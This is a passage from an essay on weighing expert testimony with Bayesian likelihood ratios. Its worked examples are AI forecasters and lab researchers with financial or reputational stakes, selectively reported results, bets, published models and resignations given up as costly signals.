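The coin-toss model suits an expert whose stakes point both ways. In an interview with Fortune (2026), a former OpenAI researcher named Ho argued that AI laboratories capture only a fraction of the value their models create. Ho also said that OpenAI equity he couldn't yet sell made up a huge proportion of his net worth, so his argument looks like a statement against interest. But he had founded a company the day before and was already getting a lot of interest in it, and a founder may gain from persuading people that the best opportunities lie outside the big laboratories. If the two stakes are about equal, his word deserves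 something like the 1.86 rather than the full 4.

Oaksford and Hahn also show why the same attack can lower a listener's confidence much more in one case than in another. They compare a sociopath who recommends investing in their own company with a doctor who smokes but tells a patient to give up. With their illustrative figures, learning that the speaker may be unreliable lowers the listener's confidence in the investment from 99.5% to 75%. The patient's confidence falls only from 99.9% to 92%, because the patient already had good reason to think smoking harmful. Likewise, the engineer's stake lowers our reader's final confidence from 50% to 27%. A reader who already knew enough to start at 90% would reach 93% instead of 97%.

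In their experiment, 32 psychology students read short dialogues and rated how convinced one of the speakers should be. In one dialogue, a woman recommends a contractor as the only firm able to do a very large job, and somebody then points out that her father-in-law owns it. Across all the dialogues, average belief in the claims fell from 50% to 37% after the speaker was attacked. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averaged ratings, but Oaksford and Hahn had adjusted the listeners' starting beliefs by hand to fit the same data and assumed that an attack roughly halves the speaker's reliability. So the experiment suggests that people's reactions follow about the right pattern, but it doesn't show that a family tie like the woman's should lower belief by that much.

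Later work supports this. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, found in two experiments that people's ratings of claims backed by an expert broadly matched a Bayesian model. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, concluded that people are extremely sensitive to whether an attack is relevant to the evidence. They doubted that jurors could disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. Readers probably can't ignore the engineer's shares either, and might do better to write down a figure for *s*.

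The engineer's answer should also change how biased the reader thinks the engineer is. Beforehand, both readers saw a 50% chance that the stake alone would make the engineer say yes. After the yes, that chance rises to 76% for our reader but only 57% for the one who started at 90%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same answer, though the more sceptical reader now trusts the engineer less. It would be a mistake to put the 76% back into the formula and discount the same yes again. That would lower our reader's estimate from 27% to 23% and use the reader's own doubts about AI as evidence against the engineer, which Christensen's principle of Independence forbids.

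### Results the reader can and can't check

Suppose the engineer now gives four experimental results as reasons. Each had a 60% chance of being favourable if the answer is yes and a 40% chance if it is no, so each favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

A result that the reader has checked still multiplies the odds by 1.5, no matter who mentioned it. If all four results hold up and the engineer had no choice about which to report, the odds rise from 1/4 to 1/4 × 1.5⁴, or about 1.27, which is a probability of 56%.

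If the reader can't check a result, the engineer's stake matters again. Suppose that half the time the engineer would call the result favourable whatever it showed. The probability of a favourable report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is no. The ratio is about 1.14, so four such reports raise the reader's probability of a yes only to 30%.

Even that assumes the engineer distorts each result independently. Perhaps some engineers report everything accurately and others describe everything as favourable, and the reader can't tell which sort this one is. Four favourable reports then have a combined ratio of 1.10 and raise the reader's estimate to just 22%. Two favourable reports would have been slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.17, because a longer run of favourable reports makes it more likely that the engineer is the second sort.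 If the reader checked one of the four and found it accurate, the estimate would rise to 30%.

People seem to understand that a doubtful source weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports an experiment in which 97 sixth-form students read short arguments. In one example, a drug was said to be safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and the information came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students found the argument more convincing with fifty experiments than with one, and the difference was larger when the source was *Science*. The formula predicts this, since readers can't check the fifty experiments and have to rely on whoever reported them. However, the study varied how reliable the source was, not whether it had a stake in the drug.

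### The professor supplies the rest

A reader who has checked all four results still shouldn't settle on 56% if the engineer chose them, for the reason that the earlier calculation with ten results illustrates. Suppose the professor now produces two unfavourable results that the engineer left out, and both experts agree that there are no others. The reader checks these too. The odds become

1/4 × 1.5⁴ × (1/1.5)² ≈ 0.56,

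which is a probability of 36%.

The engineer's motive no longer matters. Let *c* be the probability that an engineer with this stake, looking at these six results, would show these four. It may be high because the engineer is biased. But it depends on the results and the stake, and is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio for everything the reader has seen is therefore

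(0.6⁴ × 0.4² × *c*) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6² × *c*) = 2.25,

and *c* cancels. Had the professor shown the favourable results and the engineer the others, the answer would be the same.

The engineer may then say, "And that is why I think the answer is yes." The reader shouldn't multiply the odds by another 1.5, the value of the engineer's bare word, because that would be the double counting Kelly warned about. It would raise the estimate from 36% to 46%. A yes from a neutral expert who had read only these six results should add nothing either. Giving it the usual factor of 4 would raise the estimate from 36% to 69%.

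An expert's opinion can still add evidence if it rests on more than the six results, such as the engineer's daily experience with AI systems. If that experience counts about as much as one result that the reader can't check, it has a ratio of 1.14 and raises the estimate from 36% to 39%.

### Which assumptions matter most

These are the reader's final estimates when one assumption changes at a time:

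| What the reader has | Assumption | Reader ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's bare yes | As above | 27% |
| | Stake alone produces a yes a quarter of the time | 35% |
| | Stake alone produces a yes three-quarters of the time | 23% |
| | Engineer's own judgement is perfect | 33% |
| All six results, checked | As above | 36% |
| | Each result is worth 1.2 | 26% |
| | Each result is worth 2 | 50% |
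| | The four favourable results count as one | 14% |
| | Reader starts at 50% | 69% |

When the reader has only the engineer's word, a better estimate of the stake helps more than a more accurate engineer. Halving *s* adds eight points, while making the engineer infallible adds six.

Once the reader has the results, the stake no longer affects the calculation. The strength of the results and whether they are independent make a much larger difference. Other ranges would produce other gaps, but a reader with limited time would probably learn more by asking whether the four favourable results all measure the same skill than by investigating the engineer's shares.

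Experts with a stake may also choose the ratios that suit them. If the engineer gives each result a ratio of 2 and the professor gives each 1.2, they will disagree by 24 points even though they accept the same six facts. So the professor's two extra results solve the problem of selection, but the reader still has to decide what the results mean.

Two forecasters' positions can be separated by only a little evidence, as a real case shows. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (November 2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Going from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which is between three and four results with a ratio of 1.5 each.

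They disagreed mainly over whether AI systems could keep improving AI research by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence too weak to make this likely in the next three years. His employer would presumably gain if people expected fast progress, so his 20% estimate looks like a statement against interest. But he has also publicly defended 2040 as his median date for full automation, which gives him a reputational stake in slower progress.

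### Bets, models and promises

A bet gives an expert a reason to be accurate, but it has to be large enough to outweigh their financial interest in the answer. Suppose the engineer privately believes the chance is 30%, owns $500,000 of shares, and could raise their value by 1%, or $5,000, by publicly predicting yes. Backing the prediction with a $1,000 bet at even odds would cost them $400 on average, so they would still come out ahead. The bet would have to exceed $12,500 to make the exaggeration unprofitable.

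This assumes the engineer is a calculating liar. For someone who sincerely believes what they would like to be true, even a small bet may help by making them think about how they could lose. Bets can also mislead. An engineer who expects the answer to be yes might still bet on no as insurance, because their shares will collapse if the answer is no.

Publishing a model helps because readers can check more of the steps between the evidence and the forecast. In this case's terms, some items worth 1.14 become worth 1.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their research alongside *AI 2027* and announced thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, in effect paying other people to do the professor's job of finding what they had left out. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.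 Readers who had taken the title as a median forecast could then correct the mistake without guessing at the group's motives.

An expert can also say in advance what would change their mind, as participants in adversarial collaborations do. The engineer might promise to say no unless an AI system passes a particular test by the end of 2027. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing if the true answer is yes and a 20% chance if it is no. If the engineer keeps the promise, a yes is again four times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. By then the reader could look at the test result instead, but the promise is still useful because the engineer had to choose the test before knowing which answer it would favour.

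Erdil and Kokotajlo made predictions for 2027 that should serve a similar purpose. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year, while Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does those things in 2027 but is not close to replacing researchers, Kokotajlo will have to explain why.

### Giving up money

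A *costly signal* is an action that someone would be unlikely to take unless they meant what they said. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, reported that the agreement lasted for life and that people who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

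OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced the threat and that he hadn't known about it, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. This hardly weakens the signal, which depends on what Kokotajlo expected to lose when he decided.

His refusal is strong evidence that he wasn't warning about AI for the money. But it can't make his opinion worth more than a sincere and unbiased expert's. In our case, even the most expensive gesture could raise the reader's estimate only from 27% to 50%, and only if money were the expert's only stake. If half of *s* came from money and half from identity, removing the money would lower *s* to about 0.25 and raise the reader's estimate to 35%.

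The refusal showed that he cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, which is evidence of how far he distrusted the company and how serious he thought the danger was. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will automate research in 2027 or in 2032. People who expect a catastrophe also have less use for money in the 2030s, so giving it up is a smaller sacrifice for them than for others. That is part of why the refusal is good evidence of his belief, but someone with a mistaken belief would find the money just as easy to give up.

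Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 raises the same difficulty. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had given up his equity to leave, and quoted him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He left two months before the equity would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took the story more or less at face value, but in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) he argues that Coxon had belonged to a network of people worried about AI catastrophe before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the network helped publicise his resignation. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel has a stake of his own, because he has spent much of his career trying to build general AI.

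If Goertzel is right about the history, we learn less from the resignation about what Coxon saw at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher with no previous opinion would have a 10% chance of resigning in protest after seeing something alarming and a 1% chance otherwise. Seeing something alarming would make that researcher ten times as likely to resign. For someone who arrived already convinced, the chances might be 30% and 20%, which would make them only 1.5 times as likely to resign. These figures are guesses, but a resignation is clearly weaker evidence when the person was already convinced. The history has no bearing on whether competition makes companies cut corners, and readers can investigate that question in other ways.

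Resignations are selected evidence too, because colleagues who saw the same things and stayed don't make the news. A reader can't tell how many of them stayed because they weren't alarmed and how many stayed because their shares were about to vest.
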